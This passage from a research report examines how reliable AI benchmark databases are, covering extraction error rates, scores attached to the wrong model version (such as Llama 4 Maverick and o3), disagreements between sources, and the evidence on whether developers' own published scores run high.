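| Timmer and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | People reading the same 43 papers | 93% | 82% | 81% | 93% | 49% |

*All figures are F1 scores. The programs could choose from a list of known names.*

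Scores appear to have gone from the hardest field to extract to one of the easiest, but part of the change comes from how the models were tested. GPT-4 Turbo had to pick out a paper's best results, whereas Gemini had to list all of them. In the column for scores, a score also counts as correct if it appears anywhere in the answers for that paper, even if the model attached it to the wrong dataset. Gemini found nearly all the numbers but often combined them with the wrong labels.

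The 49% is also a harsh measure. A complete record in *MetaLead* has six fields, including two that most aggregators don't need: the training dataset and whether the result is a baseline. Small differences in wording, such as "CoNLL-2003 English (test)" instead of "CoNLL-2003 English", count as errors. And the models tested are well behind those of late 2026, which would probably do better.

Even the method of averaging can change the results a lot. In their position paper, Timmer and colleagues repeated one of the GPT-4 experiments and got a recall of 48% when they averaged across papers, but 35% when they pooled all the records. Small differences between systems tested in different studies therefore mean little.

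### Checks of finished databases

Forecasters need to know how many of a database's records are wrong. Park, Kang and colleagues (2025) come closest to answering this in *Can LLMs Help Uncover Insights about LLMs?* They used GPT-4o to build LLMEvalDB, a database of 18,127 records from 1,737 papers, covering four models: GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro. A program picked out the tables reporting those models' results, and GPT-4o extracted the records and searched the rest of each paper for details of the setup.

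Two doctoral students then checked 40 records, each from a different paper. The model name and metric were always right. The score was right 98.8% of the time, the dataset name and the number of worked examples in the prompt 95%, and the prompting method 86%. About 5% or 6% of the records had an error in the model, dataset, metric or score.

With only 40 records, that estimate is very rough. If two of the 40 were wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the whole database's error rate would run from about 1% to 17%. The students also sometimes disagreed with each other, and they were checking answers that GPT-4o had already given, which can make mistakes easier to miss.

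About 30% of the records did not give the prompting method, and half did not give the number of examples. The students' check suggests that the papers had usually not reported these details, so more careful copying would not have recovered them.

Other evidence suggests that the data are good enough for some purposes. Park and colleagues used LLMEvalDB to repeat an earlier manual analysis, and likewise found that asking models to reason step by step helps mainly with mathematical and symbolic problems. The result held when they used only peer-reviewed papers. However, they compared scores from the same table, which share most of their setup. A trend line usually compares scores from different papers, so the result offers only limited support for using such data in forecasts.

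How accurately scores are copied depends heavily on the source. *Parameter Golf* (2026) used a program to extract language-model scores from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. In a sample of 70, the program made one mistake, an error rate of 1.4%. But when it found a possible score in 389 of the 481 pull requests that had no leaderboard entry or structured results file, an AI reviewer rejected 240 of those scores as invalid. The reviewer kept the other 149 but corrected 14 of them, or 9%.

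Programs can also make errors when they only need to extract one number from each paper. For *Automatically Extracting Scientific Metrics with LLMs*, Duan and Guerzhoy annotated 200 papers on ImageNet by hand, looking only for top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's first guess was right. Programs made errors because papers referred to the dataset ambiguously, gave the number only in a table, or did not report top-1 accuracy at all.

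### What an audit would have to establish

Outsiders have audited a live AI leaderboard, but for a different kind of error. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined HAL, which ranks AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). The auditors decrypted HAL's archived test runs, replayed the programs that scored them, and found mistakes in how the software ran and scored the tests. None of the mistakes changed which generation of models was stronger, but they distorted finer comparisons of accuracy and cost. Comparing HAL's published table with its own output would not have caught them, because the output was wrong too.

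Related cases suggest that roughly 1% to 10% of copied scores have a wrong number or label. The low end fits well-structured sources, such as the easier pull requests, and the professionally staffed biological databases, which had error rates of 1.6% to 4%. The high end fits messy sources and is close to the share of medical trials in which Xu and colleagues found a clear-cut error. An aggregator that imports another leaderboard's results file is probably near the low end, while one that relies on volunteers or unchecked AI to read papers could be above 10%. This range is a judgment, and no one has measured the rate for Papers With Code, Epoch AI's external records or LLM Stats.

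One person could estimate the error rate in about 40 hours by checking 300 records from different tables, since the experts in Park and colleagues' study needed about eight minutes per table to extract the data by hand. If 15 of the 300 were wrong, the 95% interval would be roughly 3% to 8%. That would be precise enough for a forecaster to judge whether copying errors are a minor nuisance or a serious problem, provided that the auditor also checked which model and benchmark each number belonged to.

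## How often is a score attached to the wrong model, benchmark or version?

Matching a score to its model and benchmark can be harder than copying the score, because the field has no standard names for either. The best evidence on how often this matching fails comes from *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a project that pools results from 30 organizations. Its software correctly identified 98% of model names, but only 87% of metrics and 77% of benchmarks. These are percentages of names, not of records, and they exclude cases where a company announces a score from a version it never releases.

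### Why names fail as identifiers

The names "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4" all appear in public records, and they may refer to different systems. "gpt-4-0613" is a snapshot, a fixed version that OpenAI dated June 13. "gpt-4" is a general name that OpenAI has pointed at different snapshots over time, so its meaning depends on the day of the test. "OpenAI GPT-4" is a label that somebody typed, and it could refer to any of those snapshots.

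A benchmark name can cover several sets of questions. FrontierMath has 300 problems in its first three tiers and 50 exceptionally difficult ones in Tier 4, and Our World in Data's FrontierMath chart covers only the first three tiers. In a database with a single "FrontierMath" column, a Tier 4 score could look like a sudden loss of ability. Mixing metrics causes similar errors. Many coding benchmarks report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and a model's pass@10 can be far above its pass@1.

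Reuel and colleagues therefore give every score an address with five levels. Their example is the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. The full address shows that the number belongs to the MATH family of benchmarks, comes from Artificial Analysis's collection, and is the accuracy on the advanced-math part of the MATH-500 benchmark. Someone who saw only "MATH" could easily compare the number with a score on different questions.

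### How Evaluation Cards matches names

Evaluation Cards is an aggregator built largely from other people's databases. On June 4, 2026, it held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results come from Every Eval Ever, a community repository that collects the output of testing software, copies of leaderboards and individual contributions. English-language benchmarks and leading models are overrepresented in the collection.

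The software first splits each source record into single results. One record from HELM, for example, contains GPT-4o's scores on five benchmarks plus their average. The software has to recognize the average as a summary, or it would count as a sixth benchmark. It then looks up each model, benchmark and metric in a table of known aliases, and stops at the first step that gives an answer:

1. Exact alias: the name is in the table exactly as the source wrote it.
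2. Normalized name: the software ignores capital letters and punctuation, so that "MMLU-Pro", "mmlu pro" and "mmlu/pro" count as the same name.
3. Trimmed name: it removes certain endings and looks again. For models, these endings indicate file formats or quantization, which means storing a model at lower numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware.
4. No match: it keeps the name unchanged and flags it for a person to review.

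Matching model names by trimming their endings is riskier than matching them exactly. A quantized model can score lower than the original, so trimming may put two different scores under one name. Reuel and colleagues kept the list of endings short to avoid merging distinct models.

Even when a score is matched to the correct model, the model name may not show which version was tested. The software files HELM's results for "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" under "gpt-4o" and keeps the date in a separate field. A forecaster who overlooked that field might use GPT-4o's original release date of May 13, 2024, which is six months too early. Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year, so the November version would look about three points further ahead of the line than it was.

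Another of the project's worked examples contains a small mismatch. It follows a GPQA Diamond score through the system but attaches a description of the full GPQA, which has 448 questions. The score is labelled correctly, but someone who relied on the description would think the model had answered all 448.

### From names to records

Reuel and colleagues tested the software by hand-checking its answers for a random sample of 200 names of each type. It was right for 98.3% of models, 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics. None of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of names out of 200, so the team must have left some names out or counted differently. Even with all 200, the 95% interval for benchmarks would run from about 72% to 83%.

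Models probably did best because the project could use two public catalogs that list them under standard identifiers. The result for benchmarks is much worse than the 95% that Park and colleagues found for dataset names in LLMEvalDB, but the tasks differ. Park's checkers asked whether a name agreed with the paper it came from, while Evaluation Cards also has to work out whether different names in two sources refer to the same benchmark.

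A forecaster needs all three names to be right. If the errors were independent, about 66% of records would have all three right (0.983 × 0.774 × 0.867). Errors probably overlap, though, because some sources write the metric and the benchmark as a single phrase, and software that splits the phrase badly will get both wrong. The share of fully correct records could range from 62% if the errors never overlap to 77% if they overlap as much as possible.

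The true share could lie well outside that range, because the team sampled names rather than records. MMLU-Pro is one of 635 benchmarks but accounts for 5,079 results, or 5% of the total. Software is more likely to recognize common names, which appear in many records. If the benchmarks it identifies correctly each have three times as many results as the ones it gets wrong, 91% of results would have the right benchmark, and the share with all three names right would rise from 66% to 78%.

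However, the team refined its matching rules on the same data it used for the test, and it acknowledges that the figures describe performance on familiar material. The software would probably do worse on a new leaderboard with unfamiliar names.

Some of the errors may also be harmless to a trend line. When the software fails to recognize a benchmark's name, it keeps the original, so one benchmark becomes two and a forecaster loses some data but doesn't gain any false data. Scores do end up under a false name when the software wrongly merges two benchmarks. The one-third figure is closer to a rough estimate of how many records a careful user would want to check. It doesn't estimate how many scores are under the wrong name, because the published percentages combine both kinds of failure.

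Databases that forecasters use should have fewer errors in benchmark names than this. The ECI, for example, draws on only 41 benchmarks. Most are well known, and one person could check every name by hand.

Misattributions in a large collection are hard to notice. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in Evaluation Cards, only one party had reported a score, so there was no second score to compare it with. Unrecognized names may have inflated that percentage. If two organizations test the same model on the same benchmark but use different names, their results will look like two pairs with one report each.

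### Headline scores from versions that were never released

Matching software helps little when a developer gives two different models nearly the same name. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which anyone can download. Willison's blog post *Llama 4* quotes Meta's announcement, which credited an "experimental chat version" with a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena. That version took second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Chatbot Arena had not yet tested the version that Meta released, and announced a few days later that it would, as The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports.

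Meta said that it experiments with many versions and that the one on the leaderboard was optimized for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the entry was correctly named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", but that nothing indicated that the result did not apply to the downloadable model. LMArena, which operates Chatbot Arena, said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena changed its policies and published more than 2,000 of the comparisons that visitors had voted on. According to The Decoder, these showed that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons.

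The rating of 1417 was correct for the model people voted on, but it is misattributed if the name is shortened to "Llama 4 Maverick", which either a person or a program that trims endings could easily do. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* gives the released model an ECI of 132, which put it 15th among the 101 models tracked at the time. The two rankings cover different models and measure different things, but neither supports second place for the version people could download.

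OpenAI's o3 also changed between its announcement and its release. In December 2024 Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that o3 could score over 25% on FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings", which means using a great deal of computing power on each problem. *Nobody's Perfect* puts the next-best model at 2%. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's figure was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

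OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch AI published its test results on April 18, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*. Epoch found that the released model scored about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* points out that OpenAI's December results had included a lower bound that matched Epoch's figure. The 25% was therefore the top of a published range, and a database that recorded only the 25% would have left out the more relevant lower bound.

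Epoch and OpenAI emphasized different causes for the 15-point gap. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power and a better scaffold (the software that guides a model through a task). It also noted that it had used an updated release of FrontierMath for its own test, as GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) reports. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said that the company had optimized the released model for speed, cost and practical use, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The gap may therefore reflect differences in the model, the setup and the benchmark version, and the two scores alone do not show how much each contributed.

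Results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1 are better evidence that the model had changed. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was not the model that ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had tested in December, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. The December model, now called o3-preview, scored 76% at its low compute setting and 88% at its high one, which used 172 times as much computing power. The released o3 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium, The Decoder reports. The two low settings may have used different amounts of computing power, which could explain part of the drop.

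The right o3 score for a forecast depends on the question. The December scores show what OpenAI could achieve in 2024 with very large amounts of computing power, while the April scores show how well the version available to customers in 2025 performed. Combining a December score with the April release date or price would be a mistake, because the system tested in December was not the one released in April.

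The Maverick and o3 cases drew attention because the companies were prominent and the gaps were large. They show that the problem exists, but not how common it is among less closely watched models.

### Papers that say only "ChatGPT"

Some sources don't state which version they tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, education and law. It placed the main model of 12,668 papers on the ECI scale, but for 1,897 of these (15%) the only name available was "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many different models.

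The 15% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the audit took most of its information from titles and abstracts. An AI program could read the full text of 563 of the "ChatGPT" papers, and 189 named a specific OpenAI model. If the others were similar, about 10% of all the papers would not state the version anywhere. Practice also varies by journal. Ko and colleagues, whose work Gringras and Salahshoor cite, found that 97% of 159 medical papers in leading journals gave a version.

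Knowing when a test was run could help a reader work out which model "ChatGPT" referred to, but only 18% of the papers with readable full text gave the date. Choosing a paper's main model also takes some judgment, because many papers test several. Two people independently coded 177 papers and agreed on the main model for 72% of them.

Gringras and Salahshoor had to assign a model to "ChatGPT" and chose GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. In the 189 papers whose full text named the model, their choice was weaker than the model used in 119 cases, equally capable in 70 and never stronger. Guessing by date can err the other way, by assigning too strong a model. Among papers that named the model in the full text, 75 ran their tests after GPT-4o came out, and 46 of those used an older model.

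A default like this can give a false impression of the literature. The audit's data lists GPT-3.5 or an older model as the main model for 995 papers from 2025 and 2026, but only 207 of those papers name GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Most of the rest say only "ChatGPT".

The audit's main measure is the gap in ECI points between the model a paper tested and the best model available at the time. The audit recalculates this gap under several assumptions about what "ChatGPT" meant.

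| Assumption about "ChatGPT" | Median gap | Growth in the gap per year |
|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023 | 10.5 | 4.1 |
| A model chosen by the date of the test | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| The most capable OpenAI model in ChatGPT at the time | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Unknown, so leave the paper out | 7.5 | 4.4 |

The size of the gap depends heavily on what is assumed about unstated versions. The lowest figure rests on the extreme assumption that every researcher used the best model available in ChatGPT, but leaving out the ambiguous papers also lowers the median by three points. The gap's growth rate stays between 3.4 and 4.4 points a year. In this case, unstated versions make it hard to say how far behind the papers are, but they have much less effect on the finding that the papers are falling further behind.

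## Why do different sources report different scores for the same model?

Sources disagree mostly because they ran the test differently, tested different versions of a model, or used a name that covers more than one model or benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where they could compare several organizations' scores for the same model, benchmark and metric. In just over half, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Records rarely contain enough detail to show why scores differ.

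### Two large disagreements

Evaluation Cards lists scores from three organizations for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems. The scores range from 84.7% at LLM Stats to 98.9% at Artificial Analysis, a gap of about 70 problems, which is far too large to be due to chance. Reuel and colleagues think the evaluation setup is the likely cause but do not say which part of it.

One possible reason is that sources test the model at different levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5 has four levels, and Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the lowest performs about as well as the older GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scored 87.2% on *MATH 500*, a leaderboard from Vals AI, which runs its own tests, so GPT-5 could plausibly score about 85% at its lowest effort. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* gives 99.4% for GPT-5 at high effort. The 98.9% score may come from a lower setting or from an average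 of several.

A matching error is also possible. MATH-500 is a subset of the larger MATH benchmark, and someone may have recorded a score on the full benchmark under the subset's name, or the matching software may have merged the two. The 84.7% looks odd next to Vals AI's results, where GPT-5 scored 96.0% and even the much smaller GPT-5 Nano scored 93.8%.

Vals AI and Artificial Analysis also report scores for GPT-5 that differ by about three points. Vals AI drew its own sample of 500 problems from MATH and wrote its own prompt. Both companies rank GPT-5 above OpenAI's older o3, which scored 94.6% at Vals AI and 99.2% at Artificial Analysis. But a table that took o3's score from Artificial Analysis and GPT-5's from Vals AI would show the newer model scoring three points lower.

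The gap is even larger for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Hugging Face reported 20.9% and the nonprofit Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. The difference probably comes from the name, because "Llama 3.2" refers to a family of models. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.2 90B* covers a version with 90 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while *When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists versions with 1 billion and 11 billion. MMLU-Pro questions have ten answer options, so guessing would score about 10%. A score of 20.9% would be plausible for a very small model and 61.8% for a much larger one. Both scores may therefore be correct for models of different sizes, but Reuel and colleagues do not give the sizes.

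### How often sources disagree

Reuel and colleagues flag a disagreement when the highest and lowest scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points on a percentage scale. They report two very different rates of disagreement.

| What they counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model-benchmark pairs with scores from only one party | 49,865 pairs | 98.2% |
| Pairs with a flagged disagreement | The other 1.8%, about 900 pairs | 7.2%, or about 65 pairs |
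| Metric groups with a flagged disagreement | 181 groups | 51.9%, or 94 groups |

A metric group contains different organizations' scores for the same model on the same benchmark and metric. Many of the 900 pairs seem to have no such group, so there was nothing to compare. For example, HELM calls its MMLU-Pro metric "COT correct", and the software keeps that separate from other organizations' "accuracy". If a model has one score of each kind, the software does not compare them.

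There are only 181 groups, so at most 181 of the 900 pairs can contain a comparison. The 7.2% rate counts the other pairs, at least 719 of them, as if the sources agreed. Leaving them out raises the rate to at least 36% (65 of 181), and it could be higher because some pairs have several metrics and therefore several groups.

For forecasters, 51.9% is the better estimate of how often two comparable scores differ substantially. Its 95% interval is about 45% to 59%, or somewhat wider because groups from the same pair are not independent. The 7.2% figure is too low because most cases in its denominator could not have produced a disagreement.

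However, both scores in a group can be correct, and some disagreements may come from wrongly matched names, so the 51.9% does not mean that half of all scores are wrong. The 181 groups are also a small and probably unusual sample, since organizations tend to test the same popular models. The figure is weak evidence about the 98.2% of pairs that have no second score.

Figures for single benchmarks need the same care. On MMLU-Pro, 166 of 401 models had scores from at least two organizations, and only six had a flagged disagreement between organizations. This low count may not mean that the other scores agree, because Reuel and colleagues do not report how many of the 166 models had scores on the same metric.

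### Missing settings

It is usually impossible to tell from the records alone why sources report different scores. Evaluation Cards has 50,461 entries, counting each combination of model, benchmark and metric once, and 96.5% of them lack at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The token limit is missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Tests of AI agents need more settings, and two of these, the plan for the test and the limits on the agent, are missing from every entry.

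This standard is low, since an entry can meet it without including the prompt. For 180 pairs with scores from both the developer and someone else, the developers' entries included none of the basic settings, and the other entries included 16.6% of them on average.

Some settings may have been published and then lost in copying. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company or service that hosted the model is unknown or missing in 98% of the rows in the repository behind Evaluation Cards. When the repository's 31 source formats are weighted equally, the host is named in an average of 27% of rows, so the formats that supply most of the rows are evidently among the worst documented.

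### How each part of the setup moves a score

The clearest evidence comes from experiments that change one part of the setup and keep the rest the same. Epoch AI ran such experiments on widely used benchmarks. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks using ten models. Its largest effects are much bigger than Epoch AI's, but many of them come from a single model whose test had broken down.

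Prompt wording and temperature seem to matter little for modern reasoning models on simple question-and-answer tests. Four popular programs for running GPQA Diamond word the prompt differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so these differences were not statistically significant, and scores from repeated runs of the same setup varied about as much. Chance alone could therefore produce a gap large enough for Reuel's team to flag.

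A badly written prompt can do far more damage. The prompt for CyberMetric, one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, shows the required answer format with a placeholder where the answer should go. Of the ten models, two mostly returned nothing, one copied the placeholder, and one continued the instructions instead of answering. All four gave valid answers once the auditors removed the placeholder.

CyberMetric's paper specifies a temperature of 1, but its published code in effect always picks the most likely next word. The scores of one small model, Primus-Merged, differed by 40 points between the two settings, mainly because the temperature affected how well the model followed the answer format.

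Scores can differ because of answer parsing, the step in which a program finds the model's answer in its response. On the benchmark RedSage-Bench, the same responses from the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole response had to match the correct answer and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. But the choice of parsing rule usually mattered much less, with a median gap of 1.3 points among the eight models it affected.

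Some programs score multiple-choice tests by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, instead of parsing a written answer. Neither method always gives higher scores. On RedSage-Bench, Google's Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the program compared probabilities and 45.7% when the model had to write an answer, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%, respectively. Gemma-4's gap of 40.9 points happens to equal the gap between the two Llama 3.2 scores, so the size of a gap doesn't reliably indicate its cause.

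Differences between testing programs were already producing conflicting scores in 2023. Batzner and colleagues recount that Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, with one program and 48.8% with another.

Limits on tokens (short pieces of text) can distort scores when they are too low for the model to finish. SecEval, another of the cybersecurity benchmarks, allowed only five tokens, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16. Every request failed, and the scoring program searched the error messages for answers. A few letters matched by chance, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16, it scored 81.4%. Reasoning models need much higher token limits. The larger gpt-oss model needs over 32,000 tokens for a proper run of GPQA Diamond, and some hosts allow fewer.

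For AI agents, the scaffold (the software around the model) often affects scores more than the prompt or temperature does. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

Agent tests also need a working computer environment. OpenAI could run only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model that solved 70% of those 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

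The hosting provider matters most for open models, because many companies offer them. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, and every model's score varied by provider. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, returned empty answers, or cut answers off before the advertised limit. Through one provider, gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels of reasoning effort because the setting never reached the model. New models had more of these problems than established ones, so a score from a model's first days may be too low.

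Epoch AI calls the provider the biggest source of variation, but it also says the scaffold has the single biggest impact. Its provider experiment probably overstates the effect on published scores from careful evaluations, because Epoch counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after up to three retries. For its public database, Epoch normally resolves such errors before reporting a score.

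The way a program connects to a provider can change a model's score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own interface and the standard one on tau-bench, a test of customer-service tasks.

### Original and standardized tests compared

Berriche and colleagues found 15 recurring kinds of failure, and every benchmark had at least two. For some choices, they measured the effect on many models, so readers can compare typical and extreme cases.

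| Choice | Models affected | Median effect | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rule to use for parsing answers | 8 of 10 | 1.3 points | 79.7 points |
| Whether to score option probabilities or written answers | 8 of 10 | 2.8 points | 40.9 points |
| Whether to ask directly, give examples or request step-by-step reasoning | 10 of 10 | 7 points | 40 points |
| Whether to give credit for related names when identifying attackers | 10 of 10 | 33.5 points | 70 points |
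| Whether to count unreadable answers in a test of rating vulnerabilities | 9 of 10 | 55.9 points | 85.4 points |

The choices about parsing and probabilities usually have a small effect on scores, and the extreme effects come from tests that went badly wrong for one model. The last two choices greatly changed most models' scores, but each applies only to particular tasks.

Leaving out unreadable answers can produce very misleading scores. On one CTI-Bench task, the original scoring program could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers. Both were right, so it reported 100%. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%, and the standardized version of the test gave 70.9%.

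That version kept the questions and correct answers but used the same prompts, parsing rules and other settings across benchmarks where possible. The auditors had to make many of these choices themselves because 44 of the 72 settings they examined could not be reproduced from the documentation alone. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark, and shifts that large occurred in 35 of the 80 combinations of model and benchmark.

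On six benchmarks, the rank correlation between the original and standardized results was between 0.42 and 0.73, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. It was 0.03 on SecEval and −0.47 on the 100-question MMLU-CS. The choice of questions does not explain the large changes in rank. When the auditors repeatedly resampled the questions, each change of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the resamples.

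These results are a reason for caution about poorly documented benchmarks, but they cannot be used as an error rate for the best-known ones. The auditors chose cybersecurity partly because failures are easy to see there, and four of the ten models were specialized for cybersecurity, including three small ones. GPT-5.4 never moved more than one place in the rankings. The standardized scores are not definitive either, because they depend on an AI judge and on choices that other experts could reasonably make differently.

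### When is a difference an error?

When two scores conflict, it helps to check whether fuller labels would make both records true. Adding the name of the testing program does this for the two LLaMA 65B scores, and Batzner and colleagues keep both as valid records. If the two Llama 3.2 scores came from models of different sizes, the numbers are right but the shared label is a misattribution. GPT-5.4's 0.3% is an error even if everyone copied it correctly, because the model never answered a question and so the score can't measure what it knows about cybersecurity, however it is labeled.

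Batzner and colleagues also found faulty runs in official results. They repeated HELM's tests of three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the scores question by question. On one benchmark, the official records for an older model, Pythia, contained only empty answers, which scored zero. In the new run, Pythia produced answers and scored low but above zero. On another benchmark, the two runs followed the same HELM recipe but used different questions because the order of the rows in the data had changed. Both scores could be right, but they should not be compared.

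Two sources can correctly report different scores for the same model because they use different units. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. On the same text, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.5 per token and 8.8 per word, and both figures reflect the same total prediction error. It would be a mistake to compare one model's perplexity per token with another's perplexity per word.

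When both scores are valid, which one to use depends on the question. Epoch AI recommends a standard scaffold for comparing models and the leading commercial agent software for finding out how much AI can do. A trend line based on standard scaffolds mainly tracks improvements in the models, while one based on the best available software also includes improvements in that software. Switching from one kind of score to the other partway through a trend line would make progress look faster or slower than it was.

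GPT-5's 84.7% on MATH-500 remains unexplained. It could be a valid score from a run at minimal effort, or a score from the full MATH benchmark mislabeled as MATH-500. Until someone traces it, a forecaster would do better to use scores from Vals AI or Artificial Analysis, whose setups are at least partly known, and to take every model's score from the same company.

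## Do developers' own scores run high?

When Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on eight leading models, the developers' published scores were less than one point higher than its own on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers have more room to make a model look better by choosing which version to submit, which settings to use and which benchmarks to publish. Checking the published scores one at a time would miss much of that.

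### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. It compared each model's published score with its own result and calculated whether the gap was larger than chance would explain.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 | 3.2 |
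| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 | 2.7 |

No difference was larger than one standard error, the typical size of a chance error in Epoch's score, so none was statistically significant. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. It also found no evidence that developers had raised their scores by majority voting, in which a model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts.

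A test like this can miss a fairly large exaggeration. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a difference has to exceed about 5.3 points to count as significant. If a developer's score really were 5.3 points too high, the test would detect it only about half the time. It would reliably detect only gaps of about 7 or 8 points or more.

Pooling the eight models gives a more precise answer. The published scores average 0.7 points higher, with a 95% range of roughly −1.2 to 2.5. Mistral had not published a GPQA result, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed. Without Mistral, the average excess is 1.1 points, with a range of −0.9 to 3.1.

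These ranges are rough. Epoch's standard errors appear to allow for luck in which questions are on the test, but much of that luck cancels out in the comparison because the developers used the same 198 questions. But the standard errors leave out chance variation in the developers' own runs.

The comparison makes it unlikely that leading developers as a group overstate their GPQA Diamond scores by more than about three points. One of them could still overstate its score by five, and the comparison covers only one model per developer. Exaggeration would also be easy to expose on GPQA Diamond, because the benchmark is short and simple to rerun, with few settings to adjust.

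Larger gaps occur, even on this benchmark. Anthropic's score for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ten points above Epoch AI's, or more than three standard errors. That model is not in the table because the table uses the newer Opus 4.1 for Anthropic. Epoch's setup may have suited the model badly, so the gap does not show that Anthropic's figure was inflated. Independent testers can score a model too low. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) acknowledges that its scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget.

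A broader comparison found a larger gap, but its evidence is weak. Donahue's *About This Project* describes an effort to match developers' scores with independent ones across many benchmarks. SPAR, the research fellowship that supported the work, reports that developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with no clear difference between American and Chinese companies. But SPAR's *How We Built This* describes an example with a 0.2-point gap as typical of the average, which contradicts the 5.0 figure.

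The project used an AI model to match names across three databases, and only 15 benchmarks had enough data. Its own audit listed 27 problems with the method, including a bias toward reasoning models when choosing variants. If the matching sometimes paired a developer's score at high reasoning effort with an independent score at low effort, the difference would look like exaggeration.

### The best of several tries

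A published score can be too high even when every test behind it was honest. Suppose a developer tests five versions of a model, all with a true score of 80%, and publishes the highest result. If random variation in each result has a standard deviation of two points, the highest of the five will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the true score, so the published score would be about 82.3%. With ten versions the excess is 1.54 standard deviations, and with 27 it is about 2.0, for a published score of about 84%.

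An independent test of the chosen version would reveal some of this luck but not all of it. If the version scored well because of random variation in its answers, its score on a second run would on average be 80%. But a version may also happen to be able to answer a few more of the questions on that test, and it will still answer them correctly when somebody else runs it. Epoch's comparison could not detect this second kind of luck.

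Developers can choose among settings as well as versions. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search and compare it. It tried many plausible prompts and found that most of the models had published scores above the median it obtained. This can happen without cheating, since a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development. Some of the excess may be legitimate if users are meant to use that prompt too.

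Scores on these tests vary enough by chance for selection to matter. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed some of GPT-6 Astra's published scores after launch. A spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version, scaffold and run, and that the new numbers were OpenAI's best estimate for the model people could use. An aggregator that copied the launch-day scores would need to update them.

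### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

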